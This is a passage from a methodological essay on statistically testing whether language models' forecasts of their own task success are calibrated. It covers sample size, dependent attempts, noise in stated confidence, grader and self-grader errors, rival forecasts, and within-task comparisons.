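In the 200-task example, forecasts average 0.767 on solved tasks and 0.736 on failed ones. The slope is therefore 0.2475 × 0.0303 / 0.0225 = 0.33, as before. The slope and the mean gap give the intercept. The joint test still requires the results for individual tasks, because W depends on the standard errors of the slope and intercept and on the correlation between the two estimates.

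No published study seems to have run the full joint test on language models' forecasts of their own success, though a recent one could exist. For the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the closest evidence appears to be the running-time forecasts in *AgentTime*, but its published regression is of forecasts on outcomes, the reverse of the regression used here.

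## Sampling error, dependent observations and noise

A study of 100 tasks can usually detect severe overconfidence, but it gives only a rough estimate of the slope. With 100 tasks, a success rate p of 0.35 and forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.14, the earlier formula gives the slope a standard error of about √[p(1 − p)] / (√100 × 0.14) = 0.34. Even a calibrated model could have a fitted slope of 0.4 or 1.6 by chance.

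### How many tasks the test needs

To have an 80% chance of rejecting calibration at the 5% level, the joint test needs about

n = 9.6 × p(1 − p) / [(mean gap)² + (1 − beta)² Var(F)]

tasks. The denominator is the miscalibration component of the Brier score. With the same success rate and spread of forecasts as above, the formula gives:

| Mean gap | Slope | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 | 100 |
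| −0.10 | 1 | 220 |
| −0.05 | 1 | 880 |
| −0.10 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 450 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1,800 |

Mean gaps of 20 to 40 points, like those in several of the studies above, are easy to detect with 100 tasks. A slope of 0.5 is harder to distinguish from the calibrated slope of 1, even though it means that forecasts are twice as spread out as they should be.

A passed test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much miscalibration it could have detected. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports minimum detectable effects for this reason. These are the smallest true effects that a design would detect 80% of the time, about 2.8 standard errors in large samples. If a slope has a standard error of 0.34, the minimum detectable difference from 1 is about 0.95, so the test could reliably detect miscalibration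 only if the forecasts were almost unrelated to success.

A forecast costs far less than an attempt, so a researcher can save a lot of money by collecting, for example, 1,000 forecasts and then running only tasks whose forecasts are far apart. If this doubles the standard deviation of the forecasts, estimating the slope equally precisely takes a quarter as many tasks. The sample should still include some forecasts in the middle, or the test can't detect a curved relationship. Choosing tasks by their forecasts doesn't bias the test, because calibration is a condition on the outcomes at each forecast, but choosing them by their outcomes does, for example by dropping tasks the model never solves.

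The chi-squared distribution is also only an approximation. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual normal approximation tends to make error bars far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For forecasts of success with one attempt per task, a simple alternative is to use the simulation behind the consistency bands to draw thousands of sets of outcomes as if every forecast were correct, and to calculate W for each set. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed W.

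### Ten attempts are not ten tasks

Researchers often run each task several times. Twenty tasks with ten attempts each give 200 rows, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 200 / 6.4 ≈ 31 independent ones.

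Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example were really 20 tasks with ten attempts each. Treating the attempts as 200 independent observations would make the standard errors 2.5 times too small and W 6.4 times too large. A calibrated model would then fail a test at the nominal 5% level about 63% of the time. Correcting for the dependence would reduce W from 80.7 to 12.6. The test would still reject calibration, but it might not if the gap between forecasts and outcomes were smaller.

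A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which requires tools and several steps of reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires information from several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time.

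These are correlations between outcomes, but the test depends on correlations between forecast errors, Y − F. If every forecast equalled the model's true success rate on that task, the errors of separate attempts would be uncorrelated, and the attempts could be pooled. But a model can be calibrated without its forecasts matching its success rate on each task. As in an earlier example, a calibrated model can forecast 0.88 for a task it never solves, and all ten attempts then have the same error. When forecasts contain little information about how tasks differ, the correlation between errors is close to the correlation between outcomes.

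More attempts soon stop helping. The information in one task can never exceed that of 1/ρ independent attempts, so at a correlation of 0.6, twenty tasks are worth at most 33 attempts however often the model runs them. Suvarna and colleagues' 100 tasks with 32 attempts each would be worth about 163. For a fixed number of runs, it is better to add tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs. (Their paper also gives a formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, which contradicts this calculation.)

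### Clustering by task

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by task. The middle part of the robust formula becomes a sum over tasks:

V = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ [Σ_c s_c s_cᵀ] (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹

Here s_c is the sum of x × e over all attempts at task c. If a task's errors all have the same sign, they add up before the formula squares them, which raises the standard error. When every task has one forecast and the same number of attempts, an easier way to get the same result is to average the outcomes for each task and run the ordinary robust regression on the averages.

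Another option is to resample tasks. A computer draws 20 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each one, and refits the line. The variation in the intercept and slope over thousands of repetitions gives their standard errors. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that does this for average scores, and the same procedure works for an intercept and slope.

Different tasks can be related too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on benchmarks with groups of similar questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has each question in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large, but on another reading benchmark the two differed by only 10%.

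In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a model's score varied across many samples of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. Tasks from the same software repository are much less alike than variants of the same template. For samples of 40 software repairs, the standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks were selected at random and 9.0 points when they came from only two repositories.

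Qiu also found that clustering works poorly with few clusters. A 95% interval from resampling templates contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. With two repositories the figure was 53%, and with one it was zero, because a single repository cannot show how repositories differ. In these cases, it worked better to estimate the correlation from other data and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Qiu studied scores rather than calibration, but a mean gap or a slope would have the same problem on a benchmark with only a few kinds of task.

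### Steps and sequences

An agent that makes a new forecast at every step produces even more rows per outcome. Barkan and colleagues' 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, could give almost 35,000 forecasts but only 499 outcomes.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to forecast at each step whether the current attempt would succeed. He computed intervals by resampling whole tasks for live agents and individual steps for recorded runs. He acknowledges that the intervals for the recorded runs understate the uncertainty, because all the steps in a run share one outcome.

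Pooling steps also gives long runs more weight. If failed attempts last 50 steps and successful ones last ten, most of the data come from the late stages of failures. Running a separate regression at each fixed point, such as before the start and after five steps, is usually clearer because each attempt then appears at most once in each regression.

If a model works through a long list of tasks in one conversation and sees its results, an error on one task may also affect its next few forecasts. The standard correction for this dependence, which Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987, adds the products of errors on nearby tasks to the middle of the robust formula, with less weight for tasks further apart. Dimitriadis and Puke allow for this kind of dependence in their tests of miscalibration and discrimination. If a model tends to be overconfident right after being overconfident,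 it isn't making full use of the feedback.

For many short sequences, clustering by sequence is simpler. That would not be enough for Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, because its 512 sequences of nine contracts draw on only 464 tasks, so a typical task appears about ten times. Errors can then be correlated both within a sequence and between appearances of the same task. Two-way clustering accounts for both by adding the covariance matrices clustered by sequence and by task, then subtracting the unclustered matrix.

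### How much forecasts vary with the wording of the request

Forecasts, like outcomes, contain noise. Asking a model twice for its probability of success on the same task often gives two different numbers, especially if the wording changes.

The best measurements come from question answering, where models state their confidence in an answer they have already given. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested models from five families on four sets of factual questions. They varied the request for confidence in seven ways, such as asking for "certainty" instead of "probability", or for a number from 0 to 10 instead of a percentage. The stated confidence for a question had an average standard deviation of 0.087 across the seven versions, compared with 0.014 when they varied only the instruction to answer the question.

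These averages include some very large swings in confidence. For a question whose answer was titanium, a large Mistral model gave equivalent answers under ten versions of the instruction, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 the other five.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found changes of a similar size in newer models, although they used only 99 questions. They kept each answer from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fixed and used different but equivalent ways of asking for the model's confidence in it. Confidence changed by an average of between 0.043 and 0.084, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

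A model's confidence in an answer can depend on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five small open-weight models correct answers and asked how likely the answers were to be right. The models' average confidence was 0.114 higher when the answer appeared in the dataset's main form than in the first alternative form listed.

Missing forecasts can add another kind of error. Hathidara recorded a forecast of 0.5 whenever an agent failed to state one in the required format. On a simulated shopping benchmark, the untrained agent used the format only 8% of the time, so its AUROC of 0.50 there mostly reflects the default value rather than the forecasts it did make. Researchers should report how many forecasts are missing and leave those tasks out of the regression.

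### How noise flattens the slope

To see what noise does to the regression, write the forecast as

F = B + u

where B is the average forecast the model would give for the task over many requests in many equivalent wordings, and u is the random deviation in one forecast. I will call B the model's belief, but only as a name for this average.

Suppose the beliefs are calibrated, so that tasks with a belief of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. The noise has no connection with the outcome, so it adds to the variance of the forecasts without changing their covariance with the outcomes. The slope becomes

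beta = Var(B) / [Var(B) + Var(u)] = Var(belief) / Var(forecast)

If the standard deviation is 0.14 for beliefs and 0.08 for noise, the slope is 0.0196 / 0.0260 = 0.75. With an average forecast of 0.5, the intercept is 0.12. Tasks with a forecast of 0.8 then succeed only 73% of the time, because noise raised many of their forecasts.

The ratio is called the reliability of the forecasts. If the noise is independent each time, the reliability equals the correlation between two sets of forecasts for the same tasks. *Look It Up* (2025) gives a rough estimate. On 100 queries, stated confidence under two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. A model with calibrated beliefs and this reliability would have a slope of about 0.86. But the models may have given different answers under the two wordings, in which case some of the variation in confidence isn't noise.

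Xia and colleagues' figure of 0.087 suggests a lower reliability. If all of it were random noise and the forecasts had a total standard deviation of 0.14, the slope would be about 0.6. But some of it probably comes from wordings that raise or lower confidence on every question. In a study that uses a single wording, such a shift would change the mean gap but not the slope.

### Testing the number or the belief

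Whether this flattening is a problem with the model or with the measurement depends on what the researcher wants to know.

An operator who acts on a single forecast per task needs those forecasts to be calibrated. If tasks with a forecast of 0.8 succeed 73% of the time, the forecast is too high, even though noise is the cause. The low slope is real miscalibration, and ordinary regression is the right test for this use.

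If a researcher wants to know whether a model's belief about its own abilities is accurate, the low slope is an artefact of measuring that belief with error, and it would be a mistake to reject calibration because of it.

The two tests can also differ in the other direction. If single forecasts have a slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, the beliefs have a slope of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so they are too close to the middle. Averaging many of this model's forecasts would improve discrimination but worsen calibration.

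### Averaging and instruments

Averaging k forecasts for each task divides the variance of independent noise by k. In the example above, averaging five forecasts raises the slope from 0.75 to 0.94. Suvarna and colleagues averaged five forecasts per task, so their results describe the average rather than the single forecast a user would normally see.

Economists have another method for variables measured with error. Ask for two forecasts of each task, F₁ and F₂, and use the second as an instrument for the first:

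beta = Cov(Y, F₂) / Cov(F₁, F₂)

If the noise in the two forecasts is independent, both covariances come only from the belief. For calibrated beliefs both equal Var(B), so the slope is 1 however noisy the forecasts are. The intercept is the average outcome minus beta times the average of F₁. A Wald test works as before, but with the instrumental-variables covariance matrix instead of the ordinary one. The slope estimate is less precise, because its standard error is larger by a factor of one over the correlation between the two forecasts, or about a third in the example.

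The method requires the noise in the two forecasts to be independent, and language models can easily violate this. Two requests with identical wording share any error that the wording causes. If the model samples its output without randomness, the second forecast is a copy of the first, and using it as an instrument does not change the estimate. The same is true if the first forecast is in the model's context and the model repeats it. The next table adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the example. The beliefs are calibrated in every case.

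| Method | Slope with independent noise | Slope with added shared error |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Average of five | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Second forecast as instrument | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Asking for each forecast in a fresh conversation, with different wording, removes much of the error the forecasts share. It doesn't help if the model misunderstands the task in the same way every time, but that error is arguably part of the model's belief.

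An instrument can also make the slope too high if the second forecast contains information about the particular attempt, as it may when the model makes it after answering. In the extreme case, a retrospective forecast is always 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so F₂ is identical to Y. With a success rate of 0.35, the formula then gives Var(Y) / Cov(F₁, Y) = 0.2275 / 0.0196 = 11.6 for a model with calibrated beliefs. Both forecasts should therefore come before the attempt.

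The formula applies only to the linear regression. Using a second forecast the same way in Cox's logistic regression doesn't generally remove the effect of noise, because the log-odds of a noisy forecast don't average out to the log-odds of the belief.

### The same data can show the opposite bias

Noise also explains why psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions mostly found them underconfident, while those who studied calibration mostly found them overconfident. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on whether they averaged the true frequencies at each stated probability or the stated probabilities at each true frequency. They reproduced both effects with a model in which people's judgements are accurate apart from random error.

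Suppose a language model's true success rate on each task is known from many attempts. Suppose also that its forecasts and success rates both average 0.5, have the same standard deviation, and have a correlation of 0.6. The slope is then 0.6 whether we regress success rates on forecasts or forecasts on success rates.

| Tasks selected | Average forecast | Average success rate | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
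| Forecast of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | Overconfident |
| Success rate of 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.90 | Underconfident |

Both rows are correct, but as with the agents' forecasts of running time, only the row that starts from the forecast is about calibration.

This matters for the common claim that models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. If "hard" means that the model mostly failed the task in the same study, chance alone produces this pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every task, forecasts 0.5 for each, and makes four attempts at each. The "hard" tasks, with at most one success, have an average success rate of 20%, and the "easy" tasks, with at least three, average 80%. The model then appears overconfident by 30 percentage points on the hard tasks and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones, even though all its forecasts were correct.

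A fair comparison needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the same outcomes. The researcher could use other models' success rates, or sort the tasks by two of the attempts and measure the gap on the other two. In this example, either method would make the gap disappear.

### Regression to the mean in human self-assessment

A well-known dispute in psychology concerns the same problem. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) reported that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were at the 12th percentile on average but guessed they were at the 62nd. The best performers slightly underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise that they are doing badly.

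Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Most people think they are better than average, and their estimates correlate only weakly with their scores, which together are enough to create the pattern. If people guess the 65th percentile on average, and each percentile of actual rank raises the guess by only 0.2, the bottom quarter will guess about the 58th percentile and the top quarter about the 73rd. The bottom quarter then overestimates its rank by 45 points and the top quarter underestimates by 15, even though the two groups don't differ in self-knowledge. In Krueger and Mueller's data, the asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the tendency to feel above average.

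Kruger and Dunning replied in the same year that these tests were too unreliable to support the conclusion. They also pointed out that in their original experiment, teaching low scorers some logic made their self-assessments more accurate, which regression to the mean can't explain. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger et al., 2008) corrected for the unreliability of the tests and found that most of the overestimation remained.

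I think the reply refutes the claim that noisy tests explain everything, but it doesn't fully answer the simpler model, because estimates can be weakly correlated with scores for two reasons. One is chance in the test scores, which is an artefact that a correction should remove. The other is people's ignorance of their own performance, which the study was meant to measure and which produces the same flat line even with a perfect test. A flat line is evidence that people in general know little about their rank, but not that low scorers know less than high scorers.

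Researchers can run a language model often enough to make chance negligible in its average score, so noisy scores can't explain why Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts are 38 points too high. Comparing groups still requires caution. As with the terminal tasks, a weaker model can have a larger mean gap mainly because it solves fewer tasks, so such a gap isn't evidence of poorer self-knowledge.

### Grading errors

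So far, Y has been the true outcome. In practice a program, a person or another model decides whether an answer is right, and any of them can be wrong. If a grader marks a share a of failures as correct and a share b of successes as wrong, the expected grade at each forecast is

E[grade | F] = a + (1 − a − b) × (true success rate at F)

If the grader accepts a fraction a of failures and rejects a fraction b of successes, the regression for a calibrated model has an intercept of a and a slope of 1 − a − b. For example, if the grader accepts 5% of failures and rejects 15% of successes, the intercept is 0.05 and the slope is 0.80. Tasks with a forecast of 0.9 then appear to succeed 77% of the time. Forecasts above 0.25 look too high, and forecasts below 0.25 look too low.

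This affects capable models most, because more of their answers are correct and so more of the grader's errors are rejections of correct answers. A calibrated model that solves 75% of its tasks would appear to solve 65%. With the usual spread of forecasts, the grader's errors alone would make the joint test reject calibration 80% of the time on a sample of about 200 tasks.

Errors of this size do occur. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule for matching answers to exact matching, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average. A drop that large would add more than ten points to a model's apparent overconfidence. The lenient rule can also mark wrong answers as correct, because it accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it.

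Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that their automatic grader had marked wrong. Four of the 14 for DeepSeek Flash were right, as were three of the 12 for Claude Sonnet 5. They also excluded one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5, and both models looked considerably better calibrated. However, they didn't also check the answers marked right, as an audit should, so theirs could only raise accuracy.

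Human graders aren't perfect either. When Xia and colleagues had two people judge 200 answers, the two agreed on 93% of them. GPT-4o, which graded the main experiment, agreed with one person on 93% and with the other on 90%.

Failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability have a similar effect. Mustahsan and colleagues counted runs that timed out after 120 seconds as wrong answers. If 5% of otherwise successful runs time out, a model that correctly forecasts its chance of solving the task gets a slope of 0.95. Whether the lower slope counts as a forecasting error depends on what the model was asked. If the prompt mentions the time limit, the forecast should account for timeouts.

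When a and b are known from an audit, the regression can use corrected outcomes:

corrected Y = (grade − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the rates above, a pass becomes 1.19 and a fail becomes −0.06. No single task can have these values, but their average at each forecast is correct, which is enough for the linear regression. The slope's standard error rises by a quarter, and by somewhat more once it includes the uncertainty in a and b. The correction assumes that both rates are the same at every forecast.

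### When the forecaster is also the grader

That assumption is least plausible when the model grades its own answers. The same misunderstanding can lead the model to forecast success and then to grade its wrong answer as correct. The grading errors are then related to the forecast, and they can push the slope towards 1 instead of flattening it.

In the standard example, the model actually solves 40% of the tasks with a forecast of 0.6 and 50% of those with a forecast of 0.9. Suppose it grades its own work and accepts 20% of its wrong answers in the first group and 40% in the second. Its measured success rates are then 52% and 70%, so the mean gap shrinks from −0.30 to −0.14 and the slope rises from 0.33 to 0.60. If it accepted a third of its wrong answers in the first group and 80% in the second, the measured rates would be 60% and 90%. These match the forecasts exactly, so the model would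 pass the joint test despite being badly overconfident.

Kim and Kang provide some evidence that models favour their own mistakes. On questions a model had answered wrongly, it was 0.044 more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's, and about as confident in it as in the correct answer. The prompt didn't say who had written each answer, so this may be because the model still finds the same answer convincing, not because it recognises its own writing. Either way, the effect on a calibration test is the same. The models were small and had no reference answer, and a grader that can see the correct answer should do much better.

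Asking the model to grade several times and taking a majority vote helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgements of one item by the same model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements. However many votes are added, the equivalent number is again limited to 1/ρ. More votes also don't remove errors that come from a shared misunderstanding.

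A different model is a better grader than the model being tested, but it may still be inaccurate. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek Flash against Wikipedia, without seeing DeepSeek's stated confidence. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Such errors would make DeepSeek look overconfident, the opposite of the bias expected from self-grading.

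The safest outcomes come from tests or reference answers that don't depend on the forecasting model. If a model has to do the grading, researchers should hide the forecasts from it and have people check a random sample of its verdicts at both high and low forecasts. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even with 50 truly wrong answers at each level, the difference between a grader accepting 20% of them at one level and 40% at the other is only about 2.2 standard errors.

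## Task difficulty as a common cause: does a good slope show self-knowledge?

When one model produces both the forecast and the answer, the two share causes. A hard task lowers the model's chance of success and may also lower its forecast. In a regression meant to measure cause and effect, a hidden common cause like this would bias the slope.

Task difficulty can affect both forecasts and outcomes without biasing the calibration test. Calibration concerns only the average outcome at each forecast, and the regression describes that average however the forecasts and outcomes came about, so it doesn't matter whether the model examined its own abilities or just copied the number from somewhere. The slope in this test doesn't estimate what would happen to the outcome if someone raised the forecast.

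A shared process makes a pass weaker evidence that the model has self-knowledge, and that its forecasts will stay calibrated when someone asks for them in a different way.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones. Based only on each task's difficulty, it had forecast 0.9 for every easy task and 0.3 for every hard one. The intercept is 0, the slope is 1 and W is 0. AUROC is 0.81, so the forecasts also discriminate well. But an outside observer who could tell easy tasks from hard ones, and knew roughly how well the model does on each kind, could have given the same forecasts.

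The second conclusion can fail even if the model and the tasks stay the same. Suppose a model writes a plan before each attempt, and half its plans are good. Good plans lead to success 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. If the model gives its forecast after writing the plan, in the same conversation as the attempt, it can forecast 0.9 for the good plans and 0.3 for the bad ones, which gives a slope of 1.

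Now suppose a researcher asks for the forecast in a separate conversation. The model writes a plan there, judges it correctly and again forecasts 0.9 or 0.3, but the real attempt follows a different plan. The model succeeds 60% of the time at either forecast, so the slope is 0.

Changing a model's settings between the forecast and the attempt can also affect the slope. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared pairs of runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to use less memory changed whether it was right on 20% of the questions, though its accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.8%. Turning on reasoning changed 15% of the results for Qwen3-8B. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. But a model usually has no information about such settings, and because overall accuracy barely moves, the mean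 gap could stay small while the slope got worse.

### Adding a rival forecast

A second forecast of the same outcomes helps to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of difficulty:

Y = alpha + beta F(self) + gamma F(other) + error

F(other) can be another model's forecast of this model's success, or the share of other models that solve the task. Economists use this regression to test whether one forecast "encompasses" another, meaning that the second adds nothing to the first. If the self-forecast is calibrated and contains everything useful in F(other), alpha is 0, beta is 1 and gamma is 0. The Wald test of these three values together again has a critical value of 7.81.

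Suppose half the easy tasks and half the hard ones involve a programming library that the model uses well. The overall success rates are still 90% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones.

| Tasks (50 of each) | Success rate | Forecast from difficulty only | Forecast from difficulty and own strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar library | 96% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Easy, unfamiliar library | 84% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
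| Hard, familiar library | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hard, unfamiliar library | 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Both sets of forecasts pass the ordinary joint test with a W of 0. If the model's own forecasts are those in the last column and an outsider sees only task difficulty, the regression gives an alpha of 0, a beta of 1 and a gamma of 0. With 200 tasks, the standard error of beta is 0.19, which is small enough to show that the self-forecasts add information beyond task difficulty.

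Suppose instead that the model sees only difficulty and the outsider has studied the model's record. Then beta is 0 and gamma is 1. The test clearly rejects the three restrictions, with a W of 34.5, even though the self-forecasts are calibrated. The restrictions are much stricter than calibration because they require the success rate to match the self-forecast among tasks that share both the same self-forecast and the same outsider's forecast.

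In practice, each forecast will often contain information the other lacks. If two calibrated forecasts have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, beta and gamma both equal 1 / (1 + r), which is 0.625 when r is 0.6. With enough tasks, either forecaster would fail the test with the other as its rival.

The hypothesis most relevant to self-knowledge is therefore beta = 0, because rejecting it means that the self-forecast adds information to the rival forecast. Rejecting the three restrictions together may only mean that someone could improve the self-forecast.

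### When the two forecasts are nearly identical

If the model and the outsider both forecast 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones, any beta and gamma that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, so the regression can't separate them. If the forecasts are merely similar, the coefficients exist but are imprecise. The standard error of beta is roughly the earlier one for a single forecast divided by √(1 − r²), where r is again the correlation between the two forecasts. For 200 tasks and forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.15, this gives:

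| Correlation between forecasts | Standard error of beta |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.67 |

When the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.95, a beta of 1 is hard to distinguish from a beta of 0. The data still determine the sum of beta and gamma fairly well, so two calibrated forecasts that are nearly identical will usually pass the test that the intercept is 0, beta is 1 and gamma is 0. They will usually also pass the reverse test, with a beta of 0 and a gamma of 1. Anyone who reports the first result should also report the second.

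The best remedy is to collect both forecasts for a large number of tasks and then run the tasks where the two forecasts differ most. As before, choosing tasks by their forecasts doesn't bias the test.

### A positive beta can come from noise

Rejecting beta = 0 doesn't prove self-knowledge either. Suppose two models both judge only difficulty, and each forecast also contains independent noise. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.14 for the underlying judgement and 0.08 for the noise, beta and gamma are both 0.43. The self-forecast gets a positive coefficient because two noisy readings of difficulty together predict the outcome better than one. Replacing the rival's forecast with the average forecast of ten such models lowers beta to 0.09.

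The rival should also capture difficulty for language models in particular. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had language models predict facts about people and things from tables of data. The performance of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both old models now, correlated at about 0.7 across datasets. Each model's performance correlated less with that of a conventional statistical model trained on the same data. Some tasks are apparently hard for language models without being hard in general, so other language models' success rates are probably a better rival than human ratings of difficulty. The models' ratings of their own skill at each task were comparatively poor predictors of success.

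The model's own true success rate on each task, which a researcher could estimate from many earlier attempts, is too strong a rival forecast to be useful as F(other). No forecast made before the attempt can add any predictive information to it, so beta will be 0 for every self-forecast that differs from the true rate, however much self-knowledge the forecast reflects.

### Comparing tasks and comparing attempts

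Another way to remove difficulty is to compare attempts at the same task. A between-task comparison checks whether tasks with higher forecasts succeed more often. A within-task comparison checks whether, among several attempts at one task, the successful ones had higher forecasts. As a regression, the within-task version subtracts each task's average from both variables:

Y − average Y for the task = beta (F − average F for the task) + error

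Every attempt at a task faces the same difficulty, so difficulty cancels out.

A prospective forecast can't pass this test. If the model sees only the task description, its forecast is the same for every attempt, so the regression can't estimate a slope and the within-task AUROC is 0.5. If the model instead makes a new forecast before each attempt, each in a separate conversation, the forecasts will vary a little, but this variation is unrelated to the outcomes, so the expected slope is 0.

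Even a perfect prospective forecaster would get these results, because it can't know in advance which attempts will succeed. Prospective self-knowledge can only show up as differences between tasks, as the model's knowledge of its own strengths does in the library example.

Within-task tests suit forecasts made during an attempt, when the model has already seen something specific to that attempt, such as its plan. Forecasts that pass contain information about the attempt and not just the task. But an outsider who read the same plan might have made the same forecast, so showing that the model has special access to itself also requires comparing its forecasts with those of another forecaster given the same transcript.

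### An agent trained to forecast its own success

Hathidara separated these effects most carefully. The agents forecast their eventual success at every step, and training rewarded forecasts close to the outcome. Most of the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The tasks were household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop).

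Hathidara calculated AUROC in four ways:

| Version | Which forecasts it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Difficulty, the attempt, position in the attempt |
| Between-task | The average forecasts of different tasks | Difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from attempts at the same task | The attempt, position in the attempt |
| Depth-matched within-task | The same step number in attempts at the same task | The attempt |

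A step's position matters because an attempt ends when the agent succeeds, while a failing agent can continue up to a limit of 30 steps. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its live ALFWorld attempts, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of all steps. Successful attempts must therefore have been about a quarter as long as failed ones on average, so a late step is a strong sign of failure. A baseline that ranked earlier steps above later ones, without using the agent's forecasts, had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the forecasts.

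The same problem affects the main results, which come from training and testing on recorded attempts. The baseline in this table uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Baseline | After training, with depth and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
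| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training improved the forecasts in all three environments, but in two of them they were still worse than the baseline. The trained forecasts did contain some information that the baseline lacked. After removing what depth and length could predict, they still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained forecasts. (The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.) The recordings contained one attempt per task, so they can't show whether the remaining information was about the task or the attempt.

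Hathidara then used four versions of the reward to train agents on live ALFWorld tasks, with several attempts at each task. Before seeing the results, he chose the within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main measure. Position predicts nothing that early in an attempt, and the baseline's pooled AUROC is 0.50.

| AUROC on live ALFWorld tasks | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
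| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

All four versions improved the pooled AUROC significantly, but none met the criterion for the within-task measure. Direct comparisons of within-task AUROC used only tasks that both agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 7 to 13 tasks per comparison. On these tasks, within-task AUROC fell by 0.026 to 0.092, but none of the changes was significant. The confidence intervals still exclude improvements of more than about 0.06.

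Training mainly made the agents better at recognising which tasks they would fail, and they recognised them sooner. At the first step, before any feedback, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Judging by the depth-matched figures, the forecasts seem to contain some information about individual attempts, but the untrained agent's forecasts already contained it.

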